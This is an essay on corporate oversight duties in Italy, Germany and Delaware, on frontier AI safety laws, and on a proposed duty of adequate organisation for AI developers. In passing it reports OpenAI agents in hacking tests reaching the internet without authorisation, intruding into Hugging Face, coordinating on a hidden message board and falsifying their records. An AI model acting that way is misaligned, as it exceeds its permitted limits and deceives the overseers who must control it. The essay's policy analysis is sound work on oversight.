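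The lower court dismissed the case because, in its view, Marchand was complaining that Blue Bell's system had worked badly, which is not enough under *Caremark*. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside tests, and its managers reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision because all those measures were management's, and the complaint supported an inference that the board had made no good-faith effort to set up any system of its own for monitoring food safety.

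Blue Bell also argued that food regulators' inspections of its plants were enough supervision. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the argument failed because nominal compliance with the rules does not imply that the board itself had a way to monitor food safety. An inspector can find listeria, and a plant manager can file the report, without any director learning of it.

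The firm thought the decision did not change the law very much, which is formally correct because the test was still bad faith. In practice, courts could now more readily infer bad faith from a board's silence about a central risk. For a company with one product that can poison people, a board record with no mention of food safety was enough to let the case continue. An office furniture maker with the same minutes would face less legal risk, because contamination is not central to its business.

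The judges decided only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, and they took the alleged facts as true. The case settled for $60 million in 2020, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

### Boeing: after the first crash

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software had pushed the plane's nose down after faulty sensor readings. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors over the company's losses, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claim proceed.

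The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that her decision covers both ways of breaching the duty. The complaint alleged that, before the first crash, the board had set up no means of overseeing aircraft safety. It had no safety committee, and its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Management's regular reports were about production and sales, and safety was not a standing item at board meetings. Engineers and test pilots raised concerns with managers, who had no instruction to pass them to the directors.

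After the first crash, Boeing's directors could no longer claim to be unaware of a problem. The jet model had been in service for little more than a year, and newspapers were reporting that the company had not told pilots about the software. The complaint alleged that the directors treated this mainly as a publicity problem, relied on the chief executive's assurances, and did not open their own inquiry. The model kept flying until the second crash. Some of the directors' own words suggested they knew the board should have been doing more, which helped the shareholders show bad faith.

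Boeing had a board that met, an audit committee and many safety engineers, but no formal channel between the engineers and the directors, so management could decide what the board heard. At OpenAI in 2026, the responders' knowledge of the message board likewise did not reach the leaders who handled the next incident, though the missing connection there was much lower in the company.

The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. The directors' insurers paid this sum to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to create an ombudsman's office where employees could raise concerns. Those changes may matter more than the money, which was roughly 1% of the more than $20 billion that grounding the aircraft reportedly cost.

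*Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas, 2021) places the decision in a series of cases in which Delaware judges let such claims proceed after a product-safety disaster. In January 2023, another Delaware decision on McDonald's extended the oversight duty to executives, who must report red flags in their own area to their superiors or the board. Plaintiffs can therefore also sue an executive who withheld a warning, though bad faith is no easier to prove.

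### Why most Delaware claims fail

The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must normally ask the board to bring it. To skip this step, the shareholder has to show with specific facts that at least half of the directors could not decide fairly, because they face a serious risk of liability themselves or depend on someone who does. Marchand's claim against the executives first failed because the lower court found one director too few who met this test. It considered W.J. Rankin independent. The Supreme Court disagreed, pointing out that Rankin owed his career to the family that ran Blue Bell and that the family had helped raise money for a college building named after him.

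The shareholder also needs those facts before suing, when the ordinary rules on handing over evidence do not yet apply. They come mainly from the right to inspect the company's books and records. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm that advises boards, concluded from the Boeing case that directors should document their oversight in a form they can show to shareholders. Most claims fail if the minutes record a safety discussion every quarter, but a court may infer that no discussion took place if the minutes record none.

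In 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The change protects companies from expensive searches through emails. It also makes it harder for shareholders to expose a board that keeps good minutes but has little interest in safety, because emails are where they might discover that the formal record is misleading.

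Courts also distinguish breaking the law from taking business risks, as in a 2022 decision about SolarWinds. Hackers had secretly altered SolarWinds software used by thousands of organisations, including US government agencies. The full board had apparently not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack became known. The court still dismissed the case because two committees were responsible for the subject, the company had not broken any specific law on cybersecurity, and weak reporting did not amount to bad faith. The judge also doubted that the *Caremark* duty covered a failure to stop other people's crimes.

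SolarWinds' customers could reasonably regard cybersecurity as at least as critical to a software supplier as hygiene is to an ice cream maker. The main difference was that detailed laws regulate food. The Delaware duty is therefore weakest where a technology is so new that lawmakers have not yet written safety rules for it.

Directors need some protection from liability. Few competent people would sit on a board for a part-time fee if every accident could cost them their savings, and a judge who knows that an accident happened will find it hard to imagine how the warnings looked beforehand. But under the bad-faith test, most poor oversight has no legal consequences.

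### The duties side by side

| | Italy | Germany | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Running a company or other collective business, even a healthy one | Developments that could threaten the company's existence; broader risks in listed companies | Risks central to the business, above all where safety laws apply |
| Standard | Arrangements suited to the firm's nature and size | Care of a prudent manager, who must prove it | Good faith; liability only for knowing neglect |
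| Main beneficiary | Company and creditors | Company, and through it creditors | Company and its shareholders |
| Who can sue | Company, shareholders with a large enough stake, creditors if the assets run short, liquidator | Company, usually through its supervisory board; shareholders with 1% or €100,000 of the share capital, if a court allows it; in some cases creditors | Shareholders on the company's behalf, after clearing the hurdle about the board |
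| Remedy | Damages; court inspection; removal of directors | Damages; dismissal; annulment of the resolution approving the board's conduct | Damages, in practice mostly settlements, often with changes to the board |

The three systems would treat Blue Bell's facts differently. In Italy, a shareholder with a tenth of the capital could have gone to court in 2014, before anyone had died, and argued that a food company with no board-level monitoring of contamination lacked adequate arrangements. In Germany, contamination at a company with one product would clearly have been a development that threatened its existence. Managers would have needed a documented system to detect it, but no auditor would have had to examine the system, because Blue Bell was not listed. In Delaware, the court heard the shareholder's claim only after people had died.

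Under German law, Boeing's managers might have argued that aircraft safety fell outside section 91(2) because the company survived both crashes, though being unable to sell its main model comes close to threatening a plane maker's existence. Section 91(3) would cover the risk even if it did not threaten the company's existence. Italian law would require elaborate arrangements because of Boeing's size and the nature of its product, but the only numerical warning signs in the Crisis Code concern unpaid debts, and Boeing was paying its bills while employees were raising concerns about the aircraft.

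Italy's duty is the easiest to enforce before damage occurs, while Delaware's produces the most detailed public accounts of what boards knew. German law does more than the others to ensure that an outsider regularly examines the company's monitoring system. These differences don't prove that companies in one jurisdiction detect danger sooner, because courts see only the companies brought before them.

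### Harm to people outside the company

The $237.5 million went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. The families of the 346 people who died received none of it, and the directors' oversight duty was never meant to compensate them. They had to rely on their own claims against the company and on a criminal case, in which Boeing agreed with US prosecutors in January 2021 to pay $500 million into a fund for them.

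In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm the company does to the wider economy, because most investors also own shares in many other companies. The Delaware court dismissed the claim and held that directors owe their duties with regard to their own firm. A bystander has even less basis for a claim than Meta's shareholders, who could not rely on losses on their other investments.

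German law is similar. The Federal Court of Justice decided in 2012 that managers owe their duty to run the business properly, in principle, to the company and not to outsiders. The government's 2020 bill for the restructuring law StaRUG would have obliged managers to take creditors' interests into account once insolvency threatened, but Parliament removed those sections before passing the law.

Italy protects creditors most directly, and these include anyone with a valid claim for damages against the company. That helps accident victims whom the company can no longer pay, but only after the accident. Outsiders may also sue Italian directors who have harmed them directly, but someone injured by a product would struggle to show that a missing treasury budget or an outdated organisation chart directly caused the injury.

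These duties still help outsiders whenever a danger to them is also a danger to the company. If Blue Bell's directors had looked after the company's interests properly, they would have asked about listeria, and three customers might have lived. The duties protect outsiders less as the harm grows beyond what the company can lose.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cause €5 billion of harm to its neighbours, and its owner has assets of €500 million. The company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is €5 million a year, while the expected harm to the neighbours is €50 million. A safeguard that prevents the accident for €10 million a year would save the neighbours five times its cost on average, but directors who consider only the company's money would have reason to reject it. With an excellent early-warning system, they would learn about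 the risk sooner but would still have the same reason to reject the safeguard.

The calculation changes if a law requires the safeguard. In all three systems, directors must keep the company within the law, even when breaking it would be profitable. Ignoring a safety law therefore also breaches their duty to the company, which gives the people who can sue them a reason to care about harm to people outside the company.

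## What AI laws already require

Frontier developers now have their own safety laws. California's has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of the most capable models since August 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All of these laws regulate in some detail how a developer reports a serious incident to the government, but they largely leave it to the developer to decide how to detect one.

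### California's published framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

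The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, among them how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, makes sure staff follow the framework, and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define "extensively". A thin description may be enough, but the developer must then do what it describes.

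Large developers must review the framework every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore still drop an inconvenient threshold, but it has to do so openly.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, these developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, which may encourage candour but prevents outsiders from checking them.

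The law requires very little record-keeping. If a developer removes passages from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. No similar rule covers agents' logs, monitors' alerts or the approvals behind a test. A developer might therefore have no logs left to show an investigator a year after an incident, even if it still has every version of its framework.

### Which incidents developers must report in California

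SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

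The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The intrusion into Hugging Face caused no deaths or injuries, and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the intrusion, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this a mistake. The law probably did not cover it, though the fourth category leaves some doubt. OpenAI was testing hacking skill rather than trying to provoke deception, and outside investigators found falsified passages in the agents' records. The developer is the first to judge whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

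Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is hurt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits it when describing the law's high bar for reports, but the bar is high even with it included. The eleven-month absence of biological filters at Anthropic would not have met it, because no model had deceived anyone and Anthropic found no harm.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the intrusion it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to work out how the state could require developers to report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

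### Protection for staff who report a danger

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list of recipients does not include journalists. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

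Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share them with anyone accused in the report. If an employee accuses the chief executive, the other directors should still hear of it within three months.

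That is fast enough for a dispute over a threshold or a missing safeguard, but too slow when an agent has reached the internet, which warrants a phone call. The definition of a protected employee is also narrow. The people at OpenAI who saw unauthorised internet access in May might not have had safety duties, and the raters on Anthropic's feedback platforms came from outside vendors. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations but helps less with a danger that breaks no law.

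The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. The European Commission also runs an online tool for anonymous reports about AI developers. But the directive may be of little use to someone who works in San Francisco, where many of the relevant decisions are made.

### What California has done so far

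From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised report on critical safety incidents every year, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. As of December 2026, the public therefore had no official count of incidents or whistleblower reports.

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in California's most important legal action over the July intrusion. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the suit does not appear to rest on SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also states that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and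 has refused to give details of all these incidents.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It also pointed to the reports it has published since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

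The older laws have some advantages for the state. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and the state would have to show that the intrusion meets the law's narrow definition of an incident. Still, the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53, whether or not anyone was harmed.

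Newsom also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In September he ordered agencies to put both laws into effect faster.

A panel he convened went further in November. Its recommendations, which are not yet law, include a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and licences for auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

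### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then.

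A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can fulfil their obligations under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk, and Meta refused to sign.

The Safety and Security chapter is more specific about internal organisation than SB 53. Signatories must assign responsibility for four tasks:

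- overseeing risk management, for example through a committee of the board
- managing particular risks, which is the job of executives and their teams
- supporting and monitoring that work, for example through a chief risk officer who does not also run research or product development
- assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate, for example through a head of internal audit

This arrangement is close to the three lines model, with the board above it. Signatories can adapt it to their size and structure. They must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code lists as one sign of such a culture an anonymous survey showing that staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.

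The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. From when it becomes aware of its model's involvement, the company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If the five-day deadline applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI, which realised what had happened on July 20, would have had until July 25 to report it, two weeks after the agents first obtained internal data.

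The Code suggests that companies find incidents by following news reports, social media and incident databases, and by making it easy for users and other outsiders to report problems. These methods make sense for a released model, but they reveal little about a model that only the developer's staff can use.

The Act is also unclear about how far it applies before a model's release. It excludes research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, but Article 55 mentions systemic risks that stem from development. The Code follows the broader reading, under which signatories should manage risks throughout a model's life. A developer that wanted to avoid the Commission's scrutiny of an experimental model would probably argue for the narrower reading.

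Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company's turnover were €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A fine of that size might concern a board more than California's $1 million, but the power to demand documents may do more to reveal a weak warning system.

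### Illinois and New York

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Apart from the audits, it largely follows the laws of California and New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit of a developer's compliance as a significant step beyond both states' laws.

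Illinois's frontier AI safety law has whistleblower rules and state reporting requirements that start on January 1, 2027, and framework and audit requirements that start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026) reports that companies must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. They must also publish a redacted version and send copies to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

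Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to those two offices within 72 hours and submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day as the first part of the Illinois law. As amended in 2026, it resembles SB 53 but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require an annual audit.

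Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers offer their models everywhere. If so, most companies will probably plan for the 72-hour reporting deadline, and California's 15-day deadline will matter less. The shorter deadline also affects early warning inside a company, because it needs to have its logs and the people who understand them ready, whereas 15 days is long enough to reconstruct an incident from scattered records.

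### The White House accord and the federal practices

There is no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that publicly promises such controls and doesn't have them may still face a claim that it misled people, which is part of California's case against OpenAI.

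On October 16, 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. The rest of the title uses the term "super intelligence" because the administration has told agencies to use it for AI.

The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits of its task or the means of human oversight. The incident can occur during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the case is mainly one for ordinary cybersecurity. The practices also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but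 presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

What OpenAI's responders found on June 27, two weeks before any harm to Hugging Face, would very likely have counted as a control incident. It would hardly have been reportable under SB 53. Anthropic's missing filters also fall outside the definition of a control incident, since no agent had acted without instructions.

The agencies advise developers to set severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance, rehearse their response, and give affected outsiders a way to report problems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that outside auditors should assess a company's monitoring, and that the company should start or resume training and tests only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Such an approval might have changed little when OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7, because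 the leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message board.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Internal use | Incident deadline | Audit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Unclear before release | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No annual audit; outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
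| Illinois, SB 315 | Covered | 72 hours | Independent, every year from 2028 | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
| New York, RAISE Act | Covered | 72 hours | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Through the company's internal controls | No binding deadline | Outside auditor | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Covered in training and testing | No binding deadline | Outside auditors recommended | None |

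### Where the laws are detailed and where they are not

The binding instruments mix principle-based rules with detailed ones. Sorted by the steps of early warning, their provisions look like this:

| Step | Principle | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Record | EU: document serious incidents | EU Code: keep incident records for at least five years |
| Detect | California: describe how the company identifies critical incidents | None on how much the monitors must cover or how fast they must work |
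| Assess | EU: assess systemic risks | California: summarise internal-use assessments every three months, unless another schedule applies |
| Escalate | EU Code: assign responsibility for risks | California: show staff reports to directors every quarter |
| Act | California: describe how the company responds to critical incidents | None on who may stop a run |
| Learn | EU Code: keep the company's framework up to date | California: review the framework every year; Illinois: annual audit from 2028 |
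| Tell the government | EU: report without undue delay | Fixed deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days |

The detailed rules mostly concern documents and dates, which a regulator can check from outside. The laws set only principles for detecting and stopping a failure, although these are the steps at which a company can still prevent harm.

SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own practices and relies on the government to verify them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that California's lawmakers took this approach because AI changes so fast that early rules can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting leaves the public exposed. A law from early 2025 that prescribed a particular monitor might well have been out of date by the time OpenAI rebuilt its system for the second time. But the government needs evidence to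 verify companies' practices, and the report recommends that California strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Complying with a warning system that does not work

SB 53 penalises developers for falling short of their own frameworks but not for writing modest ones, which gives them a reason to promise less. For example, a developer might promise to "monitor high-risk internal use" and then monitor its coding agents but not the agents in its hacking evaluations, because it has never classified evaluations as high-risk use. It would have kept its promise under SB 53 even though its most dangerous tests are unmonitored. If it had promised to monitor every agent, the same gap would have been a violation.

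An Illinois audit might not find this company's monitoring gap. An auditor who only compares the company's conduct with its framework will find that the monitors run where the company said they would. To find the gap, the auditor would have to list every place where agents work and ask why the framework omits some of them.

The summaries of internal risk have a similar weakness, since a company can summarise only what it has assessed. A summary based on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report would have left out the feedback platforms, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

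A signatory of the EU Code could appoint a board committee, a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit, and hold quarterly meetings with full minutes, without telling the engineer on duty on a Friday evening when to stop a run. The Code's general requirement to define responsibilities at every level could cover that decision, but a regulator reading an organisation chart might not check whether the signatory had assigned it.

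Reporting deadlines can favour the company with the worse monitoring system. Suppose two developers in California each have a critical safety incident on March 1. The first detects it within an hour but spends 16 days arguing about whether it qualifies before reporting it. The second notices nothing until the following February, then reports within 14 days. Only the first has missed the deadline, because the 15 days run from discovery. The report must include the date of the incident, so the Office of Emergency Services would see the eleven-month delay, but SB 53 sets no limit on how long detection may take.

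## Whether a general duty of adequate organisation would work for AI developers

A developer can obey every AI law now in force and still have a warning system that misses the most dangerous failures. A general duty of adequate organisation is one possible remedy. It would require, roughly, that a frontier developer maintain organisation, records and controls suited to the risks of its models, so that it detects safety failures in time to limit them.

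The duty resembles Italy's article 2086, with safety failures in place of insolvency. It has no fixed list of measures. A company would have to do more as the danger grew, so hacking tests with the filters off would require far more than a model that summarises documents. A developer could breach the duty before anything went wrong, and a serious failure would not in itself be a breach. California's SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework, whereas under this duty a regulator could also object that the framework was too weak.

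### Who has proposed something similar

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the closest proposal on method. It recommends that lawmakers start with high-level principles for frontier AI and add more detailed rules as good practice emerges. In the meantime, they should have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The paper's sample principles are about the models, for example that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. A duty of organisation covers less, because it concerns only whether the company would notice a failure in time.

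Schuett and colleagues also list seven assumptions behind their advice, including that many safety practices are immature, that regulators have limited expertise, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

Montagnani and Passador (2026) describe a duty of "AI due care" in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*. They present it as an interpretation of the duty of care directors already owe, not as a new duty. They focus on companies that use AI, for instance to hire staff or grant loans. Directors need not read code, but they must know enough to question a system. Inaction can breach the duty, whether directors lack the required procedures and records, never ask how the system works, or knowingly tolerate its risks.

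These three failures could also occur on a developer's board. If directors knew that no monitors ran on dangerous tests and let the tests continue, they would be tolerating a known risk. If they never asked where the monitors ran, they would have failed to question the system.

Petrin (2026) notes in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that when people harmed by AI have sued, courts have generally held the companies that build or use it responsible. He argues that managers can learn from these judgments what they must guard against. He considers managers' existing duties flexible enough for now, but in the long run he expects their personal decisions to matter less and the systems and controls they set up to matter more. He also thinks a company should owe a duty to use AI safely even if no individual made a mistake, which is close to a duty of adequate organisation.

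Only Kruszewska, in *AI for ALL*, proposes a special corporate framework for AI developers. She calls Britain's principle-based approach to AI progressive but incomplete, because it leaves out how the companies are governed. Her reforms concern directors' duties, takeovers and mergers more than monitoring and logging. None of these four proposals builds on the Italian or German duty of early detection.

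### Why a principle might work better than a list

A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. To set a sensible limit, lawmakers have to know what speed is safe. They mostly lack the equivalent knowledge about AI safety, and Schuett and colleagues point out that the companies have much of the relevant expertise. But a regulator who could not design a good monitor may still be able to spot a gap in a company's explanation of its monitoring.

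American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements, which did not prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. From the 1990s, they moved towards principles. They had started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators start with less, so they have even more reason to be careful about prescribing details.

Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. For years, developers trained models to refuse harmful requests mainly by using human feedback. By 2024, newer research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. A law that prescribed the older method would have discouraged companies from trying the newer one. Schuett and colleagues therefore want even voluntary standards for monitoring to set objectives, such as a certain level of resistance to misuse, and let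 developers choose the techniques.

The best argument for a general duty is that it covers gaps nobody has thought of. Lawmakers listing specific requirements in early 2025 might well have required biological filters on public apps and on the software that business customers use. Anthropic would have complied even though its feedback platforms had no filters. Its own specialists had not thought of those platforms as a risk, and lawmakers would probably not have either. A general duty would have required the company to have some method of finding such gaps.

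But developers also have reasons to interpret a principle in their own favour, because they profit from moving fast and other people bear much of the harm. Schuett and colleagues concede that this could be an argument for either principles or rules, since companies that cannot be trusted with a principle may also game a rule, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. They recommend close oversight. Without it, a general duty would probably achieve less than a short list of rules that outsiders could check.

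### Principle 3 and the Metro Bank case

British banks already have a duty of this kind. Under Principle 3 of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, a firm must have adequate risk management systems and take reasonable care "to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively". In November 2024, the FCA fined Metro Bank £16,675,200 for breaching this principle.

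The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a failure much like Anthropic's. In June 2016, Metro Bank introduced software to monitor customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, a coding error left the account's details out of the data sent to the software. The software then rejected that customer's transactions until somebody updated the account record. The error affected about 166,000 accounts, and the bank found it only in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to another system.

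By December 2020, the error and other faults had left more than 60 million transactions unmonitored, about 6% of the total, worth over £51 billion. When the bank reviewed these transactions, it submitted 153 further reports of suspicious behaviour to the authorities.

Junior staff had noticed that the monitor was rejecting data and tried to warn their superiors in 2017 and 2018. In January 2018, a committee responsible for financial crime agreed to review the problem, but someone removed the decision from the final minutes because the problem did not yet seem substantiated. The committee did not discuss it again until the bank found the coding error 15 months later. When other staff raised the matter again in 2018, the bank assigned a more junior employee to take it up with a senior one, and no substantive action followed.

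The bank did not introduce a daily count until December 2020. The count compared the records sent to the monitor with those the monitor had received or rejected, and staff were emailed if the totals did not match. The same check would have exposed Anthropic's missing filters. The bank's coding error could be fixed within months, and after July 2019 at least 99.7% of the transactions meant for monitoring reached the monitor, but the bank could not have known this at the time because it was not yet counting them.

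Metro Bank settled, which reduced its fine by 30% from £23,821,700 and meant that no tribunal tested the FCA's reasoning. The case still shows that a regulator can base specific criticisms on a very general rule. The FCA faulted the bank for not checking that its data was complete, lacking an adequate process for rejected records, and not acting on its staff's warnings.

### Vagueness and hindsight

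A company that has to be "adequately" organised may not know what to do, and two officials may judge the same arrangements differently. Companies might spend too much or too little on precautions, depending on how cautious they are. This uncertainty would be a serious burden for a small business, but a frontier developer can afford lawyers and safety specialists, and can ask the regulator what it expects. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could discuss each company's arrangements with it before imposing any penalty. Published decisions would also make the duty clearer over time. After the Metro Bank case, for example, any British bank should know that it has to count what its monitoring system receives.

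The more troubling objection is that hindsight makes a missing control look obvious after an accident, so a regulator may conclude that a reasonable company would have had it. Petrin sees a related difficulty in managers' duty of oversight, because the harder it is to anticipate what an AI system will do, the harder it is to show that managers did something wrong.

The FCA's *PRIN 1.1 Application and purpose*, its guidance on the principles, limits this danger in two ways. The regulator has to prove that the firm was at fault, and a firm does not breach Principle 3 just by failing to control or prevent a risk that nobody could have foreseen. Metro Bank only had to expect that some data might go missing, as data often does, and not the specific error affecting accounts that customers used on their first day. An AI developer can likewise predict that a monitor will sometimes fail to run, even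 though it cannot predict every way in which its agents will misbehave.

### Paper compliance and weak regulators

Any duty to organise produces documents, and documents can replace the activity they describe. Montagnani and Passador borrow the phrase "rituals of verification" for this and fear that the EU AI Act's procedures will encourage it. A general principle carries the same risk. Metro Bank had a working group, a steering group and minutes, but the warning was lost in the minutes.

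A regulator can reduce the problem by examining results instead of policies. It can ask for yesterday's count of unmonitored agent sessions, or have someone plant a harmless failure and time the company's response. A company could still prepare for such tests, but it would need controls that mostly work to do well on unannounced ones.

These checks require skilled staff, whom AI companies can pay far more than a public agency. Schuett and colleagues want regulators eventually to be able to judge a company's safety case without outside help, and suggest that some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. These officials would learn much more than visitors do, but they might also come to share the developers' views, so an agency would have to rotate them.

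Enforcement can also be slow. Metro Bank told the FCA about the coding error in May 2019, and the fine came nearly five and a half years later. At the recent pace of releases, about 18 major AI models would appear in that time. Such a late fine may deter other companies, but it cannot make the model involved safer. An AI regulator would therefore need powers to act sooner. The FCA can use its principles as grounds for changing what a firm has permission to do, or for asking a court to order it to stop. Comparable powers over AI developers would let a regulator halt unmonitored tests within days, before settling any fine.

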